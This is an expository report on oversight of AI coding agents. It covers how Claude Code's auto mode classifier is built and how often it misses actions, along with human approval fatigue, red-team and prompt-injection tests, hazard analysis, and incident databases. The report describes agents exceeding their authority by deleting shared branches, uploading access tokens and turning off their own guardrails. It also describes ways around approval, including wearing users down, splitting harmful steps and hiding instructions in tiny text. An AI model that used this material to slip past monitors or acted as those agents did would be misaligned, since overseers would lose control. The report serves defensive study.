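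In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three ways of involving people. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
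|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approves some actions and refers the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A reviewer that recognises every problem therefore gives limited protection if it only asks the user what to do. The rules did not help much either, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

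These approvals may not all have been mistakes. When asked to approve each action, 88% of participants agreed to an unrequested phone call to the airport, and by agreeing they arguably authorised it. Only 21% agreed to a public post announcing that they were travelling. The participants also had no real money or messages at stake.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's prompts with an automatic decision. A proposed action can pass through four steps:

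1. **Allow rules.** The software lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It also honours narrow permissions the user has set, but suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python command.
2. **Edits inside the project.** These go ahead without a model's review, because developers can inspect them later through version control.
3. **Fast filter.** A language model receives every other action, including shell commands and web requests. It answers only yes or no, with an instruction to "err on the side of blocking".
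4. **Reasoning stage.** If the filter flags the action, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before giving a final verdict.

The model follows a written template. One part describes the user's trusted environment, which by default is only the current code repository. Another contains more than 20 rules about what to block, such as disabling logs, searching for usable passwords or changing resources the agent did not create. A third lists exceptions. Under the template, the model must also treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

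Auto mode withholds the agent's own messages from this model, since an agent might argue that the user had implicitly approved an action. It also withholds the results of tool calls, where prompt injections usually arrive. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the model worse at catching overeager actions.

Without the results, the model lacks evidence for judging some actions. If an agent proposes cancelling job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the model cannot determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since given the model selected facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

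A separate detector scans tool results for prompt injections before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious. Auto mode also reviews tasks that one agent hands to another. Without that check, the second agent's instructions would look as if the user had written them.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to step in. If no user is available, it ends the process.

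When an agent can retry after a block, most false alarms lead only to another attempt, but an overeager agent also gets more chances to take an action that should be blocked. If the check misses 17% of such actions and its errors are independent, an agent that tries three times would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through.

### The trade-off between the two stages

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the organisation.

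| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Attempts to send data out missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces false positives and adds misses. If *a* is the share of harmful actions that the filter misses, and *c* is the share of flagged harmful actions that the reasoning stage releases, then

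total misses = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*

With *a* at 6.6% and a total of 17%, *c* is about 11%. The reasoning stage released about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had flagged, but it also more than doubled the misses. This is a good tradeoff when harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones.

The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions. Nine misses would give that figure, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% is not a whole number of cases out of 52, and Anthropic does not explain why.

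Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate on the same cases it used to tune the filter and to decide what information the model should receive, so the rate on unfamiliar actions could well be higher. The cases were actions that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged afterwards, so they leave out harm that nobody noticed.

Anthropic's internal log records incidents in which overeager agents deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. In each case the agent was trying to complete the user's task.

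In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approving model identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tries to overwrite the project's shared history. The model identifies this as destructive but treats the request as permission for it. In other cases, it treats approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

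### The comparison with human reviewers

Before making auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, Anthropic compared it with human approval. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

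Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. Neither would have stopped another 110. Requiring both to approve every command would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0%, with auto mode alone, to 89.6%.

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue. However, Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, so people who worked through more prompts may have differed in other ways.

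*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a model of human attention that a more cautious guardrail can be less safe if its prompts tire the reviewer. Suppose a session contains ten dangerous actions. One guardrail refers eight of them to a person, with few other prompts, and the person stops 17% of the eight, or 1.4 on average. A more cautious guardrail refers all ten among hundreds of prompts, and the person stops 5%, or 0.5 on average.

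The size of auto mode's advantage is harder to generalise. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were working in a test environment, not on projects they cared about. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, but each person answered only 18 prompts, which described the consequences in plain language. Testing with clearly dangerous commands also favours the model, because it typically misjudges whether the user consented, not whether an action is dangerous.

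Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model graded them for harm the user had not explicitly requested. Serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what work they did.

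Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The advice makes sense if such reviews are rare enough for people to concentrate on them.

### Attacks written for the test

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the project as a pilot meant to develop the method.

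Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode, mainly by giving it more context about the environment. Apollo then tested the updated version on attacks it had not shared. It caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across the shared and unshared attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

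Anthropic does not separately report the miss rate on the held-out attacks. If it had also started at 12%, the two changes would have brought it to about 8%. The improvement therefore seems to have carried over to unseen attacks, though the same team had designed them. These attacks are closer to new examples of known kinds of failure than to failures nobody had thought of.

Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and it ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, which is less than one in 720. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an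 older model, so they were not adapted to the ones it tested.

An automatic reviewer reduced successful attacks more for a model that was easier to attack. In the same evaluation, 19.03% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, compared with 5.83% under OpenAI's auto-review.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but wants independent confirmation of the injection results. He doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise a harmless-looking instruction to run a malicious package. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports a working attack on Claude Code in its standard auto mode, with models including Sonnet 5, one of the three in the Trajectory Labs test.

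### Independent tests of approval systems

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. In April they tested auto mode on 128 requests with a clear purpose but an unclear target, scope or risk. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation.

Part of the problem was that auto mode allows edits inside the project without the model's review, and these made up 36.8% of the 253 actions. When the usual command-line program was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. The model also made many errors on the 160 actions it did review, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocking 31.9% of the authorised ones.

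Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Their result suggests that the weakness that typically causes Anthropic's misses becomes much worse when most requests are vague. The test also predates the improvements Anthropic announced in August.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates a different weakness, that the text of a command may not reveal what it does. For example, `make clean` runs whatever instructions a project's Makefile lists under `clean`. It may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

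The CAPER system runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's environment and records which files it changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. CAPER keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state.

The researchers used two sets of tasks. SABER contains 682 development requests that could lead to harm, and YoloFS-Ext contains 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a second version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

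| System | SABER: tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext: tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, because both systems ran inside Claude Code with the same agent and the same reviewing model. The reviewing model was not Anthropic's, so the figures for auto mode may not match the product people use. Wu and colleagues built CAPER and designed YoloFS-Ext around the weakness CAPER addresses, which probably explains why CAPER's advantage is much larger on YoloFS-Ext than on SABER.

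Without the report, CAPER's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It blocked the same share when a model predicted the effects from the command and files, although harm fell to 3.9% of tasks. Only a report of the observed effects kept both harm and the blocking of safe twins low. But that report covers a single run, and a malicious tool could detect the sandbox and delay its harmful actions.

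*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests JevAct, a system that converts a written policy into code checks and yes-or-no questions. Code checks facts such as dates and amounts, and a model answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the user asked for a cancellation. If a check fails, the agent can revise its action up to twice, after which its next proposal goes ahead unchecked. This makes JevAct a weaker barrier than auto mode. The study also measures completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

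On telephone-support tasks, all eight agents succeeded in all three attempts at a task more often, but the gain disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer. On airline tasks, four of six agents improved by the same measure and two got worse.

In a small comparison, GPT-4.1 completed 50.0% of airline tasks without JevAct, 57.1% with the model's questions alone, 68.0% with the code checks alone and 72.0% with both. Most of the benefit thus came from the code checks, which rely on facts that need no judgement. For another agent, sending actions back at random helped as much as the full system, so part of the benefit may come just from a second attempt.

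The researchers also examined 101 incorrect actions and found that 42 failed none of the compiled questions, because the questions covered the airline's policy and the mistakes concerned what the customer had asked for.

### Failures absent from the classifier's examples

Auto mode combines a reactive guardrail with a general requirement that actions be authorised. Anthropic tuned the classifier on overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had examples of them, and the block rules cover familiar kinds of danger. But the authorisation requirement, like a rule about effects, applies whatever the cause of a failure, so it could in principle stop one that is unlike any known example.

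CAPER's results support this when the harm is clear. Its reviewer had no rule about deployment tools that overwrite source code, but it could tell from the report that a user who asked for a deployment had not asked for that. The reviewer was limited by the information it had rather than by how general its question was.

More information about an action helps the reviewer less when the user's request is ambiguous. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) notes that a model can interpret an action as within the user's request where a person interprets the request more narrowly. If a user asks an agent to delete "old branches", a better description of the deletion does not settle whether the user meant to include shared branches. The reviewer has to either guess or ask the user, which brings back the prompts and the fatigue they cause.

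None of these tests removed a whole category of failure from auto mode's instructions and tuning examples, so it is unknown how much worse auto mode does on a wholly new kind. Researchers could test this by deleting, for example, every rule and example about passwords, then measuring how many attempts to use a stranger's password the general question still caught. Fomin's prompt classifiers caught far fewer openly harmful requests after he removed that whole category from training, so the general question may not catch most of these password attempts.

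Anthropic's classifier should now never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user seems to have agreed. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule removes the risk that the classifier misreads consent, but Anthropic could write it only because it had already identified sending such data out as dangerous.

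## Looking for failures that have not happened yet

Developers can write a rule against a danger before its first incident only if they can find the danger first. They can reason backwards from the harm they want to prevent, run an agent through many invented situations, or use the failures they have seen to estimate how many remain.

### Reasoning backwards from losses

Engineers in aviation and other high-risk industries use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to apply it to real projects. Traditional techniques look for parts that could break. According to the *STPA Primer*, STPA also covers accidents in which no part breaks but the design is flawed or the parts interact badly.

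The analyst models the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. An agent is a controller because it calls tools and reads the results, and so is the user who instructs it. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the work into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the boundary of the system, and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss.
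2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what feedback comes back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that create a hazard in some circumstances.
4. Work out the scenarios in which a controller would take one of those actions.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, using three tools that list events, change an event and send an email. They start with the people affected and what each values. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Other attendees value timely notice, so another loss is hearing of a change too late. The two resulting hazards are an email that contains private details and a moved meeting that an invitee does not know has moved.

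Thomas lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the agent's emails.

| How the command is unsafe | Unsafe action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | It moves a meeting and emails nobody | Email every attendee after each change |
| The agent gives it when it should not | It tells a colleague about the user's medical appointment | Leave out details of events the recipient is not attending |
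| It comes too early, too late or out of order | It announces a new time before the calendar accepts the change, which then fails | Send the email only after the calendar confirms the change |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | It emails three of five attendees and ends the task | Check the emails sent against the attendee list |

In Doshi and colleagues' main example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's coworkers. No attacker is involved, and every tool works as designed. The fourth step of STPA shows how this could happen. The listing tool returns the details of every event, so the appointment is in the model's context when it writes the email. The developer can then hide unrelated events from the model, as well as turn the constraint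 into an enforced rule.

Writing down all the losses also helps with conflicts between constraints. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy of blocking every email once the agent has listed events. But the agent has to list events to find the clash, so this policy could leave attendees uninformed, which is the other loss.

The analyst in this example had to realise that users value privacy and that the agent could email people who should not know everything in the calendar, but did not have to imagine that particular appointment. STPA therefore requires foresight about losses and about who controls what, but less foresight about causes. Even this may be too much to foresee for a general-purpose agent. Doshi and colleagues restrict their approach to agents with a narrow job, because a general agent's scope is too wide for anyone to state its safety requirements precisely.

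### Hazard analysis of a coding agent and its overseers

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. They based a generic company on public documents and listed six losses and eight hazards. One hazard was a mismatch between the safeguards and the abilities of the model in use. The three controllers in the control structure were the safety team, the company's engineers and the agent itself.

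One unsafe control action they found was the safety team stopping the agent too late, after it has done harm. This can happen without any component failing, either because the team sees the need to stop the agent but the company's decision procedure is slow, or because the warning is waiting in a queue.

The paper is from June 2026, and staff at both OpenAI and AISI stopped their agents too late that summer. Carlucci and colleagues had described this type of control failure before much of the harm occurred. The match is less impressive than it looks, because an STPA analyst asks whether each command could come too late, so the list will always include some late command. The analysis would have been useful if it had led somebody to measure the time between an alert and a stop, which is one of the figures the researchers want companies to report.

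They also applied two related methods. They used the first, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, to check whether published safety frameworks specify who is responsible for each control. Four control actions had no named owner, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a deployment. The frameworks named one controller that could expand a deployment but none that could scale it back. Companies may have assigned these duties without saying so, but the researchers treat the lack of a published assignment as the finding.

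The Functional Resonance Analysis Method looks for ways in which ordinary variation can add up to a loss even though the controls work as designed. Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns, among them these:

- Over several months, staff grant exceptions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while the amount of agent-written code grows. Each change is reasonable, but they all weaken the controls in the same direction.
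- A company upgrades its model overnight, while its monitors are still tuned to the old one.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation before its code and then tends to confirm the explanation.

Anthropic guards against something like the last of these when it withholds the agent's own messages from the model that approves its actions.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that much of their analysis depends on judgement, and that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They used language models to generate some of the scenarios, which could bias the selection. They did not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice, and they did not rank them, because the necessary data are not public. The functional resonance method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not suit an agent that deliberately evades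 its controls.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that an AI system can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard. It identifies commands with the wrong timing or duration as especially difficult, because AI can act much faster than the people who control it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a language-model tool that performs hazard analysis. The hazards included unlogged model calls, reports issued with unresolved errors, and tampered descriptions that steer the analysis. Developers who automate hazard analysis to save effort therefore also need to analyse the tool they use.

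These studies show that STPA can identify plausible hazards, but none tested whether an analysis made in advance included the failures that later occurred, or whether it did better than an ordinary brainstorm. The share of future failures that STPA would find is therefore unknown.

### Lists of failure modes

It takes less work to prepare from a list that others have compiled. Microsoft's security testers published a widely used one, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, in April 2025. According to its abstract, it came from a failure mode and effects analysis, a method of going through a system and cataloguing how it could fail. Carlucci and colleagues rejected this method for their own study because it concentrates on individual components and is less suited to failures that arise between them.

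The list's makers considered past incidents and agents that they expected to exist later, and they drew on interviews and threat modelling. A year of attacking deployed systems then let them check the list. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the findings confirmed some predictions, falsified others, and included failures that they had not anticipated. They added seven categories to the list.

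Some of the additions were newer than others. "Goal hijacking", in which an attacker changes the agent's ultimate goal, was mostly covered already by the old category of agent compromise. The first version had no meaningful precedent for attacks on agents that operate a screen, in which an attacker might hide instructions in text too small for a person to read.

The original 2025 list included bypassing human approval, the failure that testers later exploited most consistently. They wore users down with requests or split a harmful result into steps that each seemed too minor to review. Some attack chains needed no human interaction once the agent had started. A team that took the list seriously would therefore have tested for this failure, but would have had no reason to look for tiny text on a screen.

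An STPA analyst examines a particular system's commands and can find failures that are on no list. Testing against a list takes less skill and time but covers only the failures on it. Microsoft advises developers to ask whether each category of failure could occur in their system, and expects the set of categories to keep growing as agents gain new abilities.

### Automated search

Computers can try far more situations than an analyst can consider. In a typical automated search, one language model writes a task, another simulates the agent's tools by returning made-up results, and a third evaluates what the agent did. The agent can delete files or send money without harming anyone because the files and money aren't real.

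ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues presented in 2023, is an early system of this kind, with 144 test cases and 36 sets of simulated tools. According to its automatic judge, even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. People who checked the failures found that 68.8% would have been real outside the simulation. The rest were products of the simulation or the judge, so a developer who fixed every reported failure would waste some effort.

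Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, tests a system through long conversations with a model that simulates users and tools. In a pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models using 111 written starting instructions. Some models tried to report supposed wrongdoing even in scenarios where the conduct was explicitly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. Few testers would have thought to look for that mistake, but people had still written the instructions that led the search towards whistleblowing.

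Searches for failures in a particular company's agents also start from what people expect. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* describes how the testing company Scale AI first lists about 15 categories of harm, each with safe, bad and borderline examples, then runs automated prompts, and then brings in human testers. In one project for a professional services firm, the human testers got the agents to break their rules 68% of the time in a task with several exchanges. This shows that determined people can succeed after an automated round, but the testers were still looking for harms in the categories listed at the start.

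A search for failures can be exhaustive if the space is small enough. Doshi and colleagues described their calendar agent in Alloy, a language for formal models, and had a program check every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. When the agent had no safety rules, the program quickly found a sequence in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules added, it found none, and harmless sequences, such as rescheduling an event and notifying people, were still possible. The result covers only the tools, labels and steps that the researchers included in the Alloy model.

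Testers can also optimise a prompt, adjusting it repeatedly until the model misbehaves. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that this search may find a prompt so strange that no user would write it. They also note that it may miss a real danger because it varies the wrong thing or stops before it reaches the worst case.

Tests can also miss failures because they differ from real use. A simulated service contains only the flaws that a person or model wrote into it. A simulation of OpenAI's service for installing software, for example, would probably have lacked the unknown flaw that let agents reach the internet. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a simulation. Short tests end before some behaviour begins, which is why OpenAI built its new evaluations from long sessions in which its model had already misbehaved.

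### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test trials without a failure. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and the question is how far above. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

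The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If each trial was one action, a clean record of 10,000 is compatible with 300 failures in the next million actions. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

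The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use, that the agent stays the same, and that the tester recognises every failure. Each assumption can fail in tests of agents.

Actions within a task depend on one another. If the 10,000 actions came from 100 tasks of 100 actions each, and failures tend to cluster within tasks, the tester has only about 100 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3% of tasks. A million actions make up 10,000 such tasks, so as many as 300 tasks could go wrong, each with many harmful actions.

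Missed failures also raise the limit. If the judge recognises only half of the failures, the limit doubles, to 600 per million actions in the original example. A new model version makes the old record much less relevant, because the trials tested a different system. If an attacker chooses the inputs, a random sample of ordinary tasks doesn't represent what the agent will face.

### The chance that the next failure is of a new kind

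The rule of three puts a limit on a failure rate, but developers also want to know how much of the variety of failures they have seen. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked on this kind of problem during the Second World War, and Good published the method in 1953. If *N* is the number of observations and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

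If a company has recorded 30 incidents and 12 of them are the only ones of their kind, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 12/30, or 40%. This is the share of incidents for which the other 29 would not have prepared the company. If every kind had appeared several times, the estimate would be zero, and further incidents would probably be repetitions.

With only 30 incidents the estimate is rough, and it depends heavily on how the company defines a kind. For example, an archive of agent incidents called Orca sorts 354 records into 12 types, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026). The article gives counts for nine of the types, and each has at least 25 records. At most three types could have a single record, so the estimate would be below 1%. If the company instead described every incident in full detail, each would be unique and the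 estimate would be 100%. For guardrails, a sensible definition would put two incidents in the same kind if a rule or training example from one would have stopped the other.

The method also assumes that incidents are independent draws from a source that does not change. Attackers copy one another, so several incidents may be copies of one attack. New models and tools bring failures that could not have occurred when the company started counting, such as the screen attacks missing from Microsoft's first list. The estimate describes the next reported incident and does not measure how much damage a new kind of failure would do.

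### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A clean test record contains more information than the rule of three uses, because some trials come closer to failure than others. A language model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a dangerous question 999 times and answer it on the next attempt. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each test query's chance of producing a given behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability, and extrapolate from the highest values.

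In this hypothetical example, the top 1% of 1,000 test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.1%. The middle column shows the base-10 logarithm of the probability without its minus sign. This value falls from 4 to 3 when the number of queries grows tenfold, which is a factor of 0.75. If the pattern continues, each further tenfold increase multiplies the value by 0.75 again.

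| Number of queries | −log₁₀ of the probability | Probability for the most dangerous query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, where the score is −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions. Because the fit uses only ten points, the forecast can change considerably from one test set to another.

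Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends more on typical queries than on extreme ones. The errors given here are averages on a logarithmic scale, converted into factors.

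| What they forecast | Error from the ten highest scores | Error from the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the most dangerous query | about 50-fold | about 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen danger level (1,000 test queries) | about 6-fold | about 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (1,000 test queries) | about 20-fold | about 320-fold |

Those forecasts were more useful than a 50-fold error suggests, because 72% were within a factor of ten and only a minority must have been very far off. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

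Those tests measured the probability of particular words. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked whether they contained the key ingredient or term. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also studied behaviour that no attacker had asked for. They gave a model up to 100,000 standing instructions, such as to act as a health or sales assistant, and then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 where no instruction in the test had made the model prefer the harmful answer. The researchers acknowledge that a choice between two written options may be a poor guide to what an agent would do with real tools.

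Testers can also use the forecasts to guide a search. With a fixed budget, they can run many queries on a cheaper model or fewer on a better one. The forecasts identified the more productive option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

The method has considerable limits for agents. It assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and the researchers did not study attackers who adapt. They tested single answers rather than tasks of hundreds of steps, and their largest deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test. Most importantly, someone has to define a behaviour before measuring its probability, so a developer could forecast how often an agent will reveal a password but not the rate of a failure that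 no one has thought to define.

### What incident databases add and leave out

Incident reports from actual use, which several groups now collect, can supply names for the failures to look for. ITWeb describes the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, which includes deleted files and databases, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* examines a ledger kept by the company Manifold Security, and Arab 48's *رصد مئات حالات فقدان السيطرة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) covers the Loss of Control observatory, which the British government's AISI funds. The totals in these collections differ because each group has its own rules for what to include.

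| Collection | Entries | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | 30 since 2022 | Incidents involving autonomous agents |
| METR | 44 | Selected cases from its own evaluations, public documents and AI companies |
| Manifold Security's ledger | 59 from July 2025 to September 2026 | Publicly reported harmful actions that the operator did not intend |
| Orca | 354, of which 127 involved confirmed harm | Incidents, research, policy news, vulnerabilities and threat reports |
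| Loss of Control observatory | More than 1,600 in 2026 | Mostly posts by users on the social network X |

None of these totals is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed in the same period. It is also unclear what should count as one incident. ITWeb mentions a single OpenAI disclosure of 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, which is more than the number of incidents in the whole Vienna database. The observatory's monthly count doubled to about 300 between June and July 2026. The increase could reflect more failures, more agents in use, or more people posting about them after the Hugging Face incident.

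The collections are more useful for the variety of failures they contain. In one report to the observatory, an agent allegedly imitated its user's writing style and gave itself new instructions, which let it get around the original ones. A guardrail that accepts anything in the user's voice would let such instructions through, and a developer who reads the report can test for that. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* also records whether each event had a safeguard in place and whether it worked, which people need to know to judge guardrails.

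Much of what would explain an incident never becomes public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that reports based on public data leave out material such as an agent's written reasoning and browsing history. Manifold Security's ledger supports this, with a full account of the root cause for only 24% of its incidents and the exact model and version for 12%. Companies took a median of 70 days from the first harmful action to disclose an incident. Sangfor can retrain its filter within a day, but a company that learns of a new failure only from another company's disclosure may wait ten weeks before it can start retraining its own.

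Some kinds of failure are also less likely to be reported. METR found no incident among its 44 in which an agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence. The 44 are not a random sample, and an agent that erased the evidence would be the least likely to appear among them, so the rule of three, which would put the share of such incidents at no more than about 7%, does not apply. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. The two OpenAI agents that turned off their own guardrails did something similar to disabling a monitor.

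Public incident records also miss many failures during development. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview* classifies only 2% of the cases in the AI Incident Database, a large public collection, as occurring before deployment. Yet the breakouts at OpenAI and the deception in AISI's test both happened during evaluations. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that AI companies and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of episodes, many of them undisclosed. Some are routine internal tests, so the figure cannot be compared with the public totals, but those totals appear to cover only a small part of what companies have seen.

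Reporting forms can exclude failures as well. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises draft European guidelines for assuming that one system causes one incident on one occasion. A form with space for one faulty system would have no place for the paper's example from Germany's fuel market, where pricing programs reacted to each other until prices rose, although nobody had told them to coordinate.

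Eurasia Review argues for also recording near misses, including the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how it was contained and the effects. People could use these records to find a new kind of failure before it does harm, provided they recognise the near miss and act on it. OpenAI had such a warning in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

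## Limiting the damage of a failure nobody foresaw

Developers will miss some failures however they search for them, so they also limit how much an agent can lose. They can set such a limit without describing the failure, but they have to know what could be lost and through which channels.

### Bounds on access, actions and time

The oldest of these measures is least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles. It gives each program only the access its job requires. For an agent, this could mean a credential that opens one folder and expires after an hour. Other measures limit where the agent can act, how much it can do, or how long a failure can continue.

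| Measure | What it bounds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | The data and systems the agent can reach, and how long a stolen credential works | The other system enforces narrow permissions, and the agent cannot get another credential |
| Isolation | Damage outside the sandbox | The operator knows every connection between the sandbox and the outside |
| Spending limit | Money lost through payments | Every payment counts towards the limit |
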